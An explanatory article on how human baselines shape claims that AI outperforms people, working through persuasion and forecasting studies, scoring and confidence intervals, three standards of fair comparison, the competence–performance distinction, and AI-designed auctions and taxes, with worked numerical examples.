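# Fair human baselines for claims that AI outperforms people at design, policy, forecasting and persuasion

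## What a claim that AI beats people compares

A human baseline is the human performance that researchers compare with an AI system's, together with the conditions under which they measured it. Researchers have compared AI systems with people, or with rules that people devised, at designing taxes and other policies, dividing money, forecasting world events and changing minds on political questions. The size of the AI's lead, and sometimes whether it has one, depends on the baseline.

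In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policy positions in text conversations. The AI shifted opinion 8.2 percentage points further than randomly chosen online workers did. When the researchers slowed the AI to human writing speed, kept its messages to human length and compared it with elite debaters who had received coaching, the difference was 0.0 points. Both results can be true because the two comparisons used different people with different preparation and placed different limits on the AI.

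A weak baseline records people performing below what they could readily achieve, and a strong one records them near their best. Citing the 8.2 points as AI's lead over skilled persuaders overstates that lead, because a suitable baseline would show a smaller one. Taking the 0.0 as a guide to a real campaign probably understates AI's advantage, because a campaign would have little reason to slow its AI down.

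### Five parts of a claim

A claim that AI beats people has five parts: the AI system, the people, the conditions for each, the task and the measure. Headlines seldom state all five. The title of Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, gives only the two sides. (A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, originally those of a research effort called the Good Judgment Project.) The post itself makes a weaker claim than its title. It puts the best AI systems at about 31 points, against 36 for the top professional forecasters, with parity perhaps six months away.

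The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in the same month. The institute runs ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasting systems, and its post has enough detail to fill in every part.

| Part | What a reader needs to know | The ForecastBench result |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | The model, and any tools, prompts or further models around it | A system from Cassi AI that searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts |
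| People | Who they were, how many, and whether they answered singly or together | Superforecasters, represented by their median forecast |
| Conditions | Time, pay, practice, information and tools on each side | People last forecast in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from there; AI systems may use tools and extra training |
| Task | What each side had to do | Give probabilities for questions from prediction platforms and public data series |
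| Measure | How performance becomes a number | Squared error of the probabilities (the Brier score, explained below) |

The row on conditions matters most here, because "parity" in this result means parity with human performance from 2024, carried forward by a statistical model. The institute warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and in July it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

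The sentence "AI outperforms humans" omits the task, the measure and the conditions, and barely identifies which AI and which people it compares. "Human level" is also ambiguous. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes between the median person, the median professional at the task, and the best people alive.

Changing one part of the comparison can reverse the conclusion even when the other four stay the same. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they answered 66.9% correctly, and 13 of the 20 models did better. When the same people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly, and only six models did better.

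Averaging across studies does not help much when the studies differ in several ways at once. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and people of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and some tested a single written message while others tested a conversation. The outcomes measured also varied, from attitude change to compliance with a suggestion to how effective people thought a message was. About 76% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain. The model, the form of the conversation and the subject together accounted for most of the differences between studies, though that breakdown rests on only twelve estimates.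 An average near zero across such varied studies is weak evidence that any particular AI system is as persuasive as any particular group of people.

### Three kinds of human opponent

Sometimes the "human" side is a rule that people devised earlier. *The AI Economist* (2021) compares tax schedules that an AI system learned with schedules from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the tax rates that are best in theory from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a tax planner built on a large language model achieved a better social outcome than the Saez framework. Beating a formula is informative if governments or economists would otherwise use it, but it gives no direct evidence of how well a person would set taxes with the same information and time.

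Other studies recruit individuals, such as the online workers and debaters in the persuasion experiments. The result then depends on how the researchers found and prepared them. A third kind of opponent is a group whose answers the researchers combine into one. The superforecaster median on ForecastBench is an example, although the forecasters need not have met. For a tournament in spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus likewise combined ten of its Pro forecasters, whom it selects for past accuracy and pays to forecast, into a single team. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

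One study can make more than one kind of comparison. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested an AI-designed way of sharing money against fixed rules, and then against people they had trained for about an hour. The two comparisons test separate claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### Mechanism design and the shared fund

A mechanism is a set of rules, such as a tax schedule, an auction or a way of sharing a fund, that turns people's actions into outcomes. Mechanism design means choosing those rules so that people following their own incentives produce a desired result. This is hard because people change what they do when the rules change.

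Koster and colleagues studied this with a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism then divides it among the players.

Suppose it divides the fund equally. One contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, and each of the four players gets 0.4 of a coin back. The contributor loses 0.6 of a coin, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If all four players start with ten coins and contribute everything, each ends the round with 16. If one player contributes nothing while the others give everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12 each. So the group does best when everyone gives, but each player does better by holding back. In the experiments, contributions under equal sharing fell over the rounds.

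Other rules give different incentives. For example, suppose one richer player has ten coins and contributes five, while three poorer players have two coins each and contribute both. The fund then holds 11 coins, which grow to 17.6. The three standard rules that Koster and colleagues used would divide those 17.6 coins as follows.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
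|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards the poorer players for giving all they had. It also gives the richer player little reason to contribute, and there is less to share without that player's coins. In the experiments, the richer player's contributions stayed flat under this rule while the poorer players' contributions rose.

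In this study, players tried two mechanisms and voted on which one to play again for money. The researchers had trained their AI system to win such votes from simulated players. "Better" therefore meant more popular with the people playing. A designer who cared only about total wealth, or only about equality, could rank the same mechanisms differently.

### Scores, effects and intervals

Forecasting studies often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

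(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The researchers average this over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.49. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages worse than 0.25 would have done better to give that answer throughout.

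By the same arithmetic, a group can be harder to beat than its average member. Suppose three people give probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that then happens. Their scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their median forecast, 60%, scores 0.16, which is better than the average score but worse than the best member's. An AI system that scored 0.19 would beat the average person but lose to the group.

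The timing of the forecasts also matters. In a backtest, the forecaster, human or AI, gives probabilities for questions whose answers are already known. A model may have learned those answers in training, so *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses questions about future events instead.

Persuasion studies usually measure the persuasive effect, which is the average shift in agreement after a conversation, in percentage points, compared with people who had an unrelated conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking, and gave the comparison group a chat about a neutral topic. That group is necessary because ratings can drift even when nobody argues for anything. The persuasive effect was 4.7 points for the random workers and about 12.9 for the AI, a lead of 8.2 points.

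Researchers usually report such a figure with a 95% confidence interval, which for the 8.2 points runs from 6.7 to 9.7. If a study free of bias were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 6.7 and 9.7, a misinterpretation listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common statistical errors. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and other professionals interpret statistics. They found persistent misunderstandings in every group, including among people who teach the subject. In practice, the interval shows which values fit the data reasonably well, provided that the study's assumptions hold.

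For the slowed AI against the coached debaters, the interval runs from −1.7 to 1.6, so the data are consistent with a small lead for either side. This is a statistical tie, meaning that the difference is too small or too uncertain to tell apart from zero. It does not prove that the two sides are equal. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the team of AI forecasters scored −1.25 against the Pro team, on a scale where zero means equal performance, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus likewise wrote that it had too little data to conclude that the true difference was zero.

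A confidence interval reflects the chance involved in which people and questions ended up in a study. It would be just as narrow if those people were unpaid, untrained or the wrong people to ask, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the human baseline was strong.

### How studies document their baselines

In *Position*, a paper calling for more rigour and openness in human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. Using a checklist they drew from research on measurement and AI evaluation, they assessed how researchers had designed, carried out and reported each baseline. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI robustly. In the lay summary, they write that most of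 the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Two common faults they give are too few people and tasks that differ between people and AI in ways that are easy to miss.

Testing too few people makes the human average imprecise. If individual scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 25 people has a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. With 100 people, the interval shrinks to about 3 points either way. An AI lead of 4 points would fall within the margin of error in the smaller study but outside it in the larger one. Giving people and the AI different versions of a task can distort the comparison more, and adding participants does not correct this. When Kang and colleagues gave people the original answer options for a set of image questions instead of only two, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. A study that gave people the longer list and the AI the shorter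 one would show the AI ahead by about that much even if the two were equally good at the task.

Kang and colleagues also counted how often papers in their own field leave out the basic facts. Of 101 papers that introduced tests of image understanding, 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, which leaves 21 with both. One paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that these are gaps in documentation and that the studies themselves may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers whether they were.

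The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers design and execution as well as reporting, so researchers can use it before they recruit anyone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI developers' reports on their models, sets out what to disclose afterwards. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also give the human results, describe the test conditions and the resources people could use, and report any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

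## Three meanings of a fair comparison

Even when a paper fully reports the conditions of a test, readers still have to judge whether those conditions were fair. A comparison between AI and people can be fair in at least three senses, each suited to a different question.

### Equal conditions, best performance and actual use

Under equal conditions, the AI and the people get the same task, instructions, information, tools, time and practice, and researchers score both the same way. If one side does better, the cause is either chance or something about that side. This standard suits comparisons of ability.

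A second standard compares people and AI at their best. Their conditions may differ, since each side gets whatever preparation, tools, time and motivation most improve its results, as long as neither hands the work to the other. This standard suits the question of what people and AI can each achieve.

The third standard compares people and AI as an employer would use them in practice, including the pay, computing, checking and delay involved. It is suited to deciding which to employ.

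All three kinds of fairness are hard to achieve. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between people and game-playing AI, lists seven ways in which conditions can be unequal. The two sides may differ in the information they receive, the actions they can take (including how fast they can act), their experience of the task, the knowledge others have compiled for them, their computing power, their emotions and fatigue, and their common sense. The review concludes that complete equality would require an AI system that was essentially a human being. Equal practice, for example, has no obvious meaning when an economist has worked for twenty years and a language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A study can therefore claim equal conditions only in the respects it names.

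Each side's best measured result is only a minimum for what that side can achieve, because a better prompt or a longer training course might raise it. The ban on handing over the work is also necessary. As Canaan and colleagues point out, people allowed to use any tool could use the AI system itself, and the same algorithm would then choose the moves for both sides.

A conclusion about whether to use AI can quickly go out of date because it depends on wages, the price of AI and local rules about who must check the work. Canaan and colleagues note that replacing people with even a "super-human" system is impractical if running it costs several times as much as hiring a person.

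### A congestion charge, with invented numbers

A congestion charge is a fee for driving in a busy area at busy times. Suppose a town wants a congestion charge, and an economist and an AI system each design one. An independent traffic model then estimates how much each design is worth to residents per year. The figures in this example are invented.

In the test under equal conditions, both sides get one working day, the same traffic counts, the same spreadsheet and one submission. Each side's design is worth £5.0 million a year.

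In the test of each side at its best, the economist spends six months on the work, interviews drivers, uses detailed traffic software and asks colleagues to criticise the drafts. The AI system uses the same software to try thousands of different charges. The economist's design is worth £7.0 million a year and the AI's £6.4 million.

In practice the town would hire the economist for three months, rather than wait six, and pay £75,000 for a design worth £6.5 million a year. The AI's design would take one month and cost £50,000, including a check by the town's own staff, and would be worth £6.0 million a year. The town counts the twelve months from the day it commissions the work. The charge the economist designs is in force for nine of them, which gives 6.5 × 9/12 − 0.075 = £4.80 million. The charge the AI designs is in force for eleven, which gives 6.0 × 11/12 − 0.05 = £5.45 million.

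| Standard (invented figures) | Economist | AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal conditions | £5.0m a year | £5.0m a year | Tie |
| Each side at its best | £7.0m a year | £6.4m a year | Economist ahead by £0.6m |
| Each side as used, first twelve months, after costs | £4.80m | £5.45m | AI ahead by £0.65m |

A headline could truthfully report that the AI matches, trails or beats the economist, depending on the row. The verdict on use also depends on the period. After the first year the economist's design gains half a million pounds a year on the AI's, so over three years the economist is ahead, by £17.80 million to £17.45 million. The fees hardly matter here, since they differ by only £25,000. The AI's first-year lead comes from starting two months earlier. (A sensible town might introduce the AI's charge at once and pay the economist to improve it, an option that none of the three tests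 covers.)

### How test conditions can hide ability

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has made the best-known case that a test can conceal what either side is able to do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, was mainly concerned with whether image-recognition systems resemble human minds. That is a different matter from whether they score as well as people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call the first "human-like" and the second "human-level". But claims that AI beats people also infer ability from scores, so the argument applies to them too. It has five steps:

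1. What a system is able to do (its competence) is different from what it does on a particular occasion (its performance).
2. Performance depends partly on constraints that have little to do with the ability in question.
3. People and machines face different constraints.
4. So a difference in performance does not by itself show a difference in ability.
5. Researchers should therefore equalise the constraints or allow for them. Any difference that remains is better evidence of a difference in ability.

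The first step comes from linguistics and the study of child development. Babies' clumsy hands make them drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. The weakness of this step is that nobody can observe ability directly, so a determined defender could excuse any failure by appealing to a hidden ability. Researchers can address this by naming a constraint, removing it and testing again. For example, chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language.

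The second step has good experimental evidence behind it, at least in vision. Image-recognition networks that had to pick from a fixed list of labels had confidently labelled meaningless-looking patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle. When Firestone and Zhou made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance. Human scores also depend on test conditions. In the image test by Kang and colleagues, the same people gained 14 points when they could read the question first and take their time.

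A flawed answer key can also hide people's ability. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine AI tests of social and common-sense reasoning. People's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched only 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some of these mismatches probably reflect doubtful labels. An AI system that had learned those labels would appear to beat people at a skill they may well have.

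The hard part of the second step is deciding which constraints have little to do with the ability being tested. Slow typing doesn't indicate a poor grasp of economics, but quick thinking may be part of debating well. Researchers have to specify the ability before they can call a constraint incidental.

The third step is hard to dispute, though the constraints change between systems. The image classifiers that Firestone discussed had to choose from a fixed list of labels. That limit rarely applies to current language models, which can answer in free text. Researchers still use the distinction for language models, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) does, but they need to work out which constraints apply to them.

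If the first three steps are right, the fourth follows, but only if it keeps the words "by itself". A difference in scores is still evidence of a difference in ability when the known constraints are too small to explain it. If slow typing could lower people's scores by at most five points and they trail by twenty, typing can't explain at least fifteen of those points. The same reasoning applies to equal scores, since people and AI may score the same despite differing in ability.

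Firestone describes three ways to carry out the fifth step. The first is to restrict the machine. Tiny changes to a picture, usually invisible to people, can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. One team passed images through a model of the human retina before they reached the networks, and the changes that still fooled the networks often fooled people who saw the pictures briefly. The second way is to restrict people, as in the experiment with the labels. The third is to adapt the task to each side. In one study, people's ability to recognise an object from a fragment of a picture dropped suddenly below a certain fragment size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. The experimenters had chosen the fragments to suit people. When another team chose fragments to suit the network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

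Some differences remain after this treatment. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone regards this as a real difference between people and those networks, but allows that another test might show that the networks have this ability. So the fifth step can strengthen a conclusion about ability without proving it.

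These errors can favour either side, since a weak human baseline overstates the AI's advantage and an idealised one understates it. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. It argues that critics have scrutinised machines' scores far more than how researchers choose and score the human equivalent.

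Firestone's argument matters most for the question of ability. It also helps in finding each side's best, since a constraint that hides ability lowers the measured best. It matters much less to an employer such as the town, which pays for performance and gets poor work if an able economist works badly under its usual deadlines.

### When equal conditions remove a real advantage

Making conditions equal can mean taking away something that makes AI useful. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, beat two professional players in private matches when it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides. DeepMind then required it to move a camera around the map, much as a person does, and it lost a public match to one of the two players. A single match can't show that the camera made the difference. Critics also complained that AlphaStar was too efficient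 at controlling many units at once. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang's reply that the research was meant to help with complex real-world problems, so it was good that the system could exploit its advantages.

The same objection applies outside games. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition, that speed affects a system's usefulness even in routine work, because fixing a coding bug within a minute is more valuable than fixing it six hours later. A persuasion study that limits the AI to human writing speed removes this advantage. So does the one-day test of the congestion charge, where the AI gains nothing by finishing early.

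People usually say that a fair comparison depends on the question, and medicine has a well-known precedent. In 1967 the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch considered a drug that patients would take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make it work better. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells the example. To learn whether the drug has an effect, researchers should make the comparison group wait 30 days too, so that only the drug differs. To learn which treatment doctors should choose, they should give the comparison group radiotherapy immediately, as would happen in practice. The delay then counts as part of the drug treatment. *Making trials matter* describes the first kind of trial as testing a biological hypothesis and the second as helping with a choice between treatments.

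This reply is sound, but it works only if researchers settle the question before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever standard gives the verdict they want. It also leaves open whether speed is part of ability. Canaan and colleagues point out that when two people compete, spectators admire the one who calculates further ahead or copes better with stress, but the same advantage in a machine may seem unfair. Researchers who slow an AI system down to compare ability should explain why they don't count speed as part of it.

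### Handicaps and the one-sided rule

An unequal test can still show who is better if the winner was the one at a disadvantage. A handicap on the AI, for example, does not weaken a finding that the AI won.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let A and P be the scores that the AI and people would get without any handicap, and let h be the number of points that a handicap costs. If the handicap falls on the AI, the lead that researchers observe is

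(A − h) − P

If a handicap lowers the AI's score, the observed lead is too small by the size of the handicap, so an AI that is ahead despite it would be further ahead without it. If the handicap lowers people's scores instead, the observed lead is too large by the same amount. Suppose an AI system leads by 6 points against people who had no practice. If practice would raise people's scores by 4 points, the AI would still lead by 2. If it would raise them by 10, people would lead by 4. The study supports a claim about practised people only if someone knows roughly how much practice raises scores.

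For example, in the experiments on sharing a common fund, the human referees could remember earlier rounds and the AI could not, so this difference doesn't weaken the AI's win.

This reasoning is much older than modern AI. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a 1957 memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, Kahn and Mann advised analysts comparing proposed systems to check whether their preferred system still wins under the other side's assumptions about performance. They call this an a fortiori argument and write that in early comparisons "we bend over backwards to hurt our system" (quoted in Isegoria's *An ingenious analyst can often discover exciting and brilliant but “obvious” things*). Medical researchers reason similarly about failure. According to *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials*, a treatment that fails under favourable conditions will not work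 in ordinary practice, but success under those conditions does not carry over to ordinary patients.

The rule gives the direction of a difference and a minimum for its size, but not an estimate of the size. It also applies only when the handicapped AI system wins. If the system loses or ties, it would have done at least as well without the handicap, but the study doesn't show whether it would have won.

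The restriction must also be a real handicap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites an OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests about dangerous biology with its safety measures than without them, though one might expect such measures to lower its score. Similarly, a word limit might improve a speaker's argument, and a deadline might stop a forecaster from spoiling a good first estimate. Researchers relying on the rule should check that h is not negative, ideally by testing the same system or the same people with and without the restriction.

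When both sides have handicaps, the rule works only if someone can show which handicap is larger. A study may limit its AI to a short message while paying its human participants a flat fee and giving them no feedback. Pointing out the AI's limit doesn't make up for the participants' lack of effort or practice.

An AI system's win over randomly chosen adults does not show how it would do against professionals, even if the AI was working under a handicap. The rule also assumes that the win was real, so it does not apply if the confidence interval includes zero. When the question is whom to employ, some apparent handicaps are part of the job. If the law requires an official to check every AI design, the comparison should include the check, and the AI deserves no extra credit for it.

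### Recent guidance

Three recent documents give advice on human baselines, but they differ on whom to test and what help to give them. Burnell and colleagues come closest to recommending equal conditions for people and AI systems, with the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the AI outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

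The framework also shows why it is hard to give people and AI identical tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test an AI system with its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it. But if the system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory. They leave the choice of tools to the designers of each test, but insist that people get at least the tools that the AI is expected to use. They also say that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the job it will do.

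A broad sample suits a comparison between AI and adults in general, but it is a poor guide to specialist work such as designing a congestion charge, which few adults have ever done. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a highly representative sample would probably miss part of the human range, and they call for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a system that reaches the 99th percentile on everything.

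*STREAM (ChemBio)* is closer to comparing each side at its best. It covers reports on whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, and it treats experts as often the most informative comparison for such tests. For full marks, developers must report what time and resources people had, how they were motivated, and how long a typical question actually took. These details matter because a poorly motivated or badly equipped group sets the baseline too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a fictional example from the standard, 15 experts work for up to eight hours with internet access but no AI assistance, and earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. For the AI side, developers must likewise describe the prompts, tools and computing limits they used to draw out the model's full ability.

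The standard rates only the quality of reporting, so a developer could comply by fully describing a badly designed test. Early compliance was also incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the standard. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

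Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to the idea of a single human level. A score "above the human average" depends on how hard the questions were and on who happened to take the test, often students or online workers. They propose to rate the difficulty of each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If that share is p, the level of the question is

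L = −log_B(p)

where B is the number of times rarer success becomes with each step up. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in a thousand could answer is at level 3. When Romero and colleagues estimated B separately for different abilities, it came to about 32 for handling large volumes of material and about 5 for knowledge. Two steps up therefore make success about 1,000 times rarer for the one and about 25 times rarer for the other. After such corrections, they report, current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities, a pattern that a single "human level" would hide.

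Their method of estimating p is less convincing than their criticism. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they ask language models to adjust the results of the groups who did take a test. To check this method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a public reasoning test, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On an international school test in mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated less closely with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted results did (about 0.83). Neither check covers the much larger step from a test's participants to the whole world.

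For the congestion charge, these documents would lead to very different human baselines: a cross-section of adults, a group of well-paid transport economists with enough time, or an estimate of how many people in the world could do the job. The economists are the most useful comparison for a town that would otherwise hire one. The world scale would be the hardest to apply, because Romero and colleagues built it from questions with right and wrong answers, and a congestion charge can't be scored that way.

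## When the human opponent is a rule or a formula

Studies of mechanism design and policy often use a published rule as the AI's opponent, because a baseline of human economists would require many of them, each with weeks to spend on the same problem. The rule might be a tax formula, a standard auction or one of the sharing rules that Koster and colleagues tested before they brought in trained people.

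Rules are convenient opponents because they cost almost nothing to run, and researchers can test them in millions of simulated rounds and repeat the comparison exactly. A well-known rule may also reflect decades of expert work. But a rule stays the same however badly it suits the setting, while a human designer could look at the first results and change the design. If an AI-designed tax beats a formula in a simulated economy, the result shows only that the tax is better than that formula in that economy. An economist who had studied the economy might have done better than both.

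Usually nobody knows how far a formula falls short of the best possible rule, but mathematicians have found that rule for some simple problems, so we can calculate the shortfall.

### Selling two items to one buyer

Suppose a seller has two items and one possible buyer. The buyer's value for each item is independent and equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and the buyer values the pair at the sum of the two. The seller knows these odds but not the actual values, and wants the highest average revenue. With only one buyer, the auction amounts to a list of prices.

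If the seller charges p for each item separately, the buyer takes an item with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) per item on average. The best price is 1/2, which earns 0.25 per item, or 0.500 in total.

The seller could instead offer both items together at a single price b. The buyer refuses if the two values add up to less than b, which happens with probability b²/2 for any b up to 1. The average revenue is

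b(1 − b²/2)

which is highest when b is √(2/3), or about 0.816. The buyer then accepts two times in three, and the seller earns 0.544.

The best possible design combines these offers. The buyer can buy either item alone for 2/3, or both for (4 − √2)/3, which is about 0.862. The buyer buys a single item about 13% of the time and both items about 54% of the time, so the seller earns 0.130 × 0.667 + 0.536 × 0.862, or 0.549.

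| Opponent | Average revenue | Lead of an AI that finds the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Each item at 0.5 | 0.500 | 10% |
| Both items together at 0.816 | 0.544 | 1% |
| Best possible prices | 0.549 | None |

The AI's design is the same in every row. A headline reporting its 10% lead would be true, but the AI leads mostly because separate pricing is a weak baseline.

Separate pricing is a reasonable opponent, because a fixed price is the best possible mechanism for selling a single item, as the economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981. *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (Hart and Nisan, 2012) shows why this result does not extend to two unrelated items, and that whether separate pricing or bundling earns more depends on the distribution of the items' values. If each item is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, selling separately earns 2 on average, while a bundle priced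 at 3 earns 2.25. If each item is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, selling separately earns 1 and the best bundle price earns only 0.75. An optimal auction would beat bundling by at least a third in the second case, simply because bundling suits that case badly.

A human designer could adapt to such differences. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer* (Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari, 2016) gives the complete solution for uniformly distributed values over any range. The seller should mix individual and bundle sales when the lowest possible values are low, as in the example, and offer only the bundle when both are high. A specialist who looked this up would match any AI system on the problem.

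Theory can also limit the possible lead. Hart and Nisan prove that well-chosen separate prices earn at least 73% of the optimum when the two values are independent and follow the same distribution. So no design, human or AI, can beat those prices by more than about 37% on such a problem. A study reporting a larger lead would have used badly chosen prices or made a mistake.

### Auctions learned by neural networks

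Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, used this two-item problem to test a system called RegretNet. One neural network allocates the items based on the bids, and another sets what each bidder pays. Training raises average revenue while reducing "regret", the most a bidder could gain by misreporting their values, averaged over many sets of values. On five one-buyer problems with known optima, RegretNet's revenue came within about 1% of the optimum each time.

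On the two-item problem, "Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning" reports revenue of 0.554 for RegretNet and 0.550 for the optimal auction, so the learned auction seems to beat the best possible one by 0.7%. The paper attributes this to a slight difference in the constraints the two auctions obey. The optimal auction earns the most revenue of any auction in which a bidder never gains by lying. In RegretNet's auction a bidder can gain by lying, by less than 0.001 on average, but the revenue figure assumes that everyone bids honestly.

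A little regret can add a lot of revenue. Suppose a buyer values one item at 0.9 and the other at 0.190. At the optimal prices, adding the second item costs 0.195, so this buyer wouldn't buy it. An auction that charged the buyer for both would leave the buyer only 0.005 worse off but earn the seller an extra 0.195. The buyer could avoid the charge by reporting a lower value for the second item, but revenue calculated from honest bids still includes it. Chance may also explain some of the excess. The researchers tested the auction on 10,000 sets of values, so the average revenue has a standard error of about 0.004.

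The result is best read as a tie between RegretNet and the theoretical optimum. That is good evidence that the method works, and it makes the results more credible on problems where nobody knows the optimum. On three such problems, with two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned between 1.4% and 3.8% more than the best auctions that an earlier computer search had found. Dütting and colleagues argue that these leads are too large for the tiny regret to explain. With up to five bidders and ten items, RegretNet also earned more than Myerson's single-item auction, whether that auction was used to sell each item separately or everything as one bundle. Selling items separately becomes optimal as the number of bidders grows, but with so few bidders there was room to improve on it.

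Comparing auctions by revenue alone can rank them wrongly. On a problem with two bidders and three items, an older computational method had revenue of 1.53 and RegretNet had 1.291. But the older method grouped values into five coarse bins to keep the calculation manageable, so it charged some bidders more than the items were worth to them. Real bidders would refuse to pay, so the higher revenue doesn't show that its auction was better.

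The regret figures also need checking. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026), a paper on deep-learning auctions, warns that the usual estimates depend heavily on the settings of the search for profitable lies, such as how many starting points it tries. If the search misses the most profitable lies, the regret estimate is too low and the reported revenue looks more trustworthy than it is.

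RegretNet has since become a baseline itself. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses it mainly for comparison, reports that it was not tuned extensively, and suggests that it may need much more training for three or more bidders. Beating a lightly tuned RegretNet can overstate progress, just as beating separate pricing can.

### How the AI Economist learned to set taxes

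In most policy problems the best possible rule is unknown. The best-known example is *The AI Economist*, a taxation study by a team mainly at the software company Salesforce. It appeared as a preprint in 2020 and as an article in *Science Advances* in 2022, and the two versions differ in their methods and results.

The main simulation has four or ten workers on a grid. They collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house. In the 2022 version, a house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. A worker's score rises with coins and falls with effort, and each extra coin adds less than the one before. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

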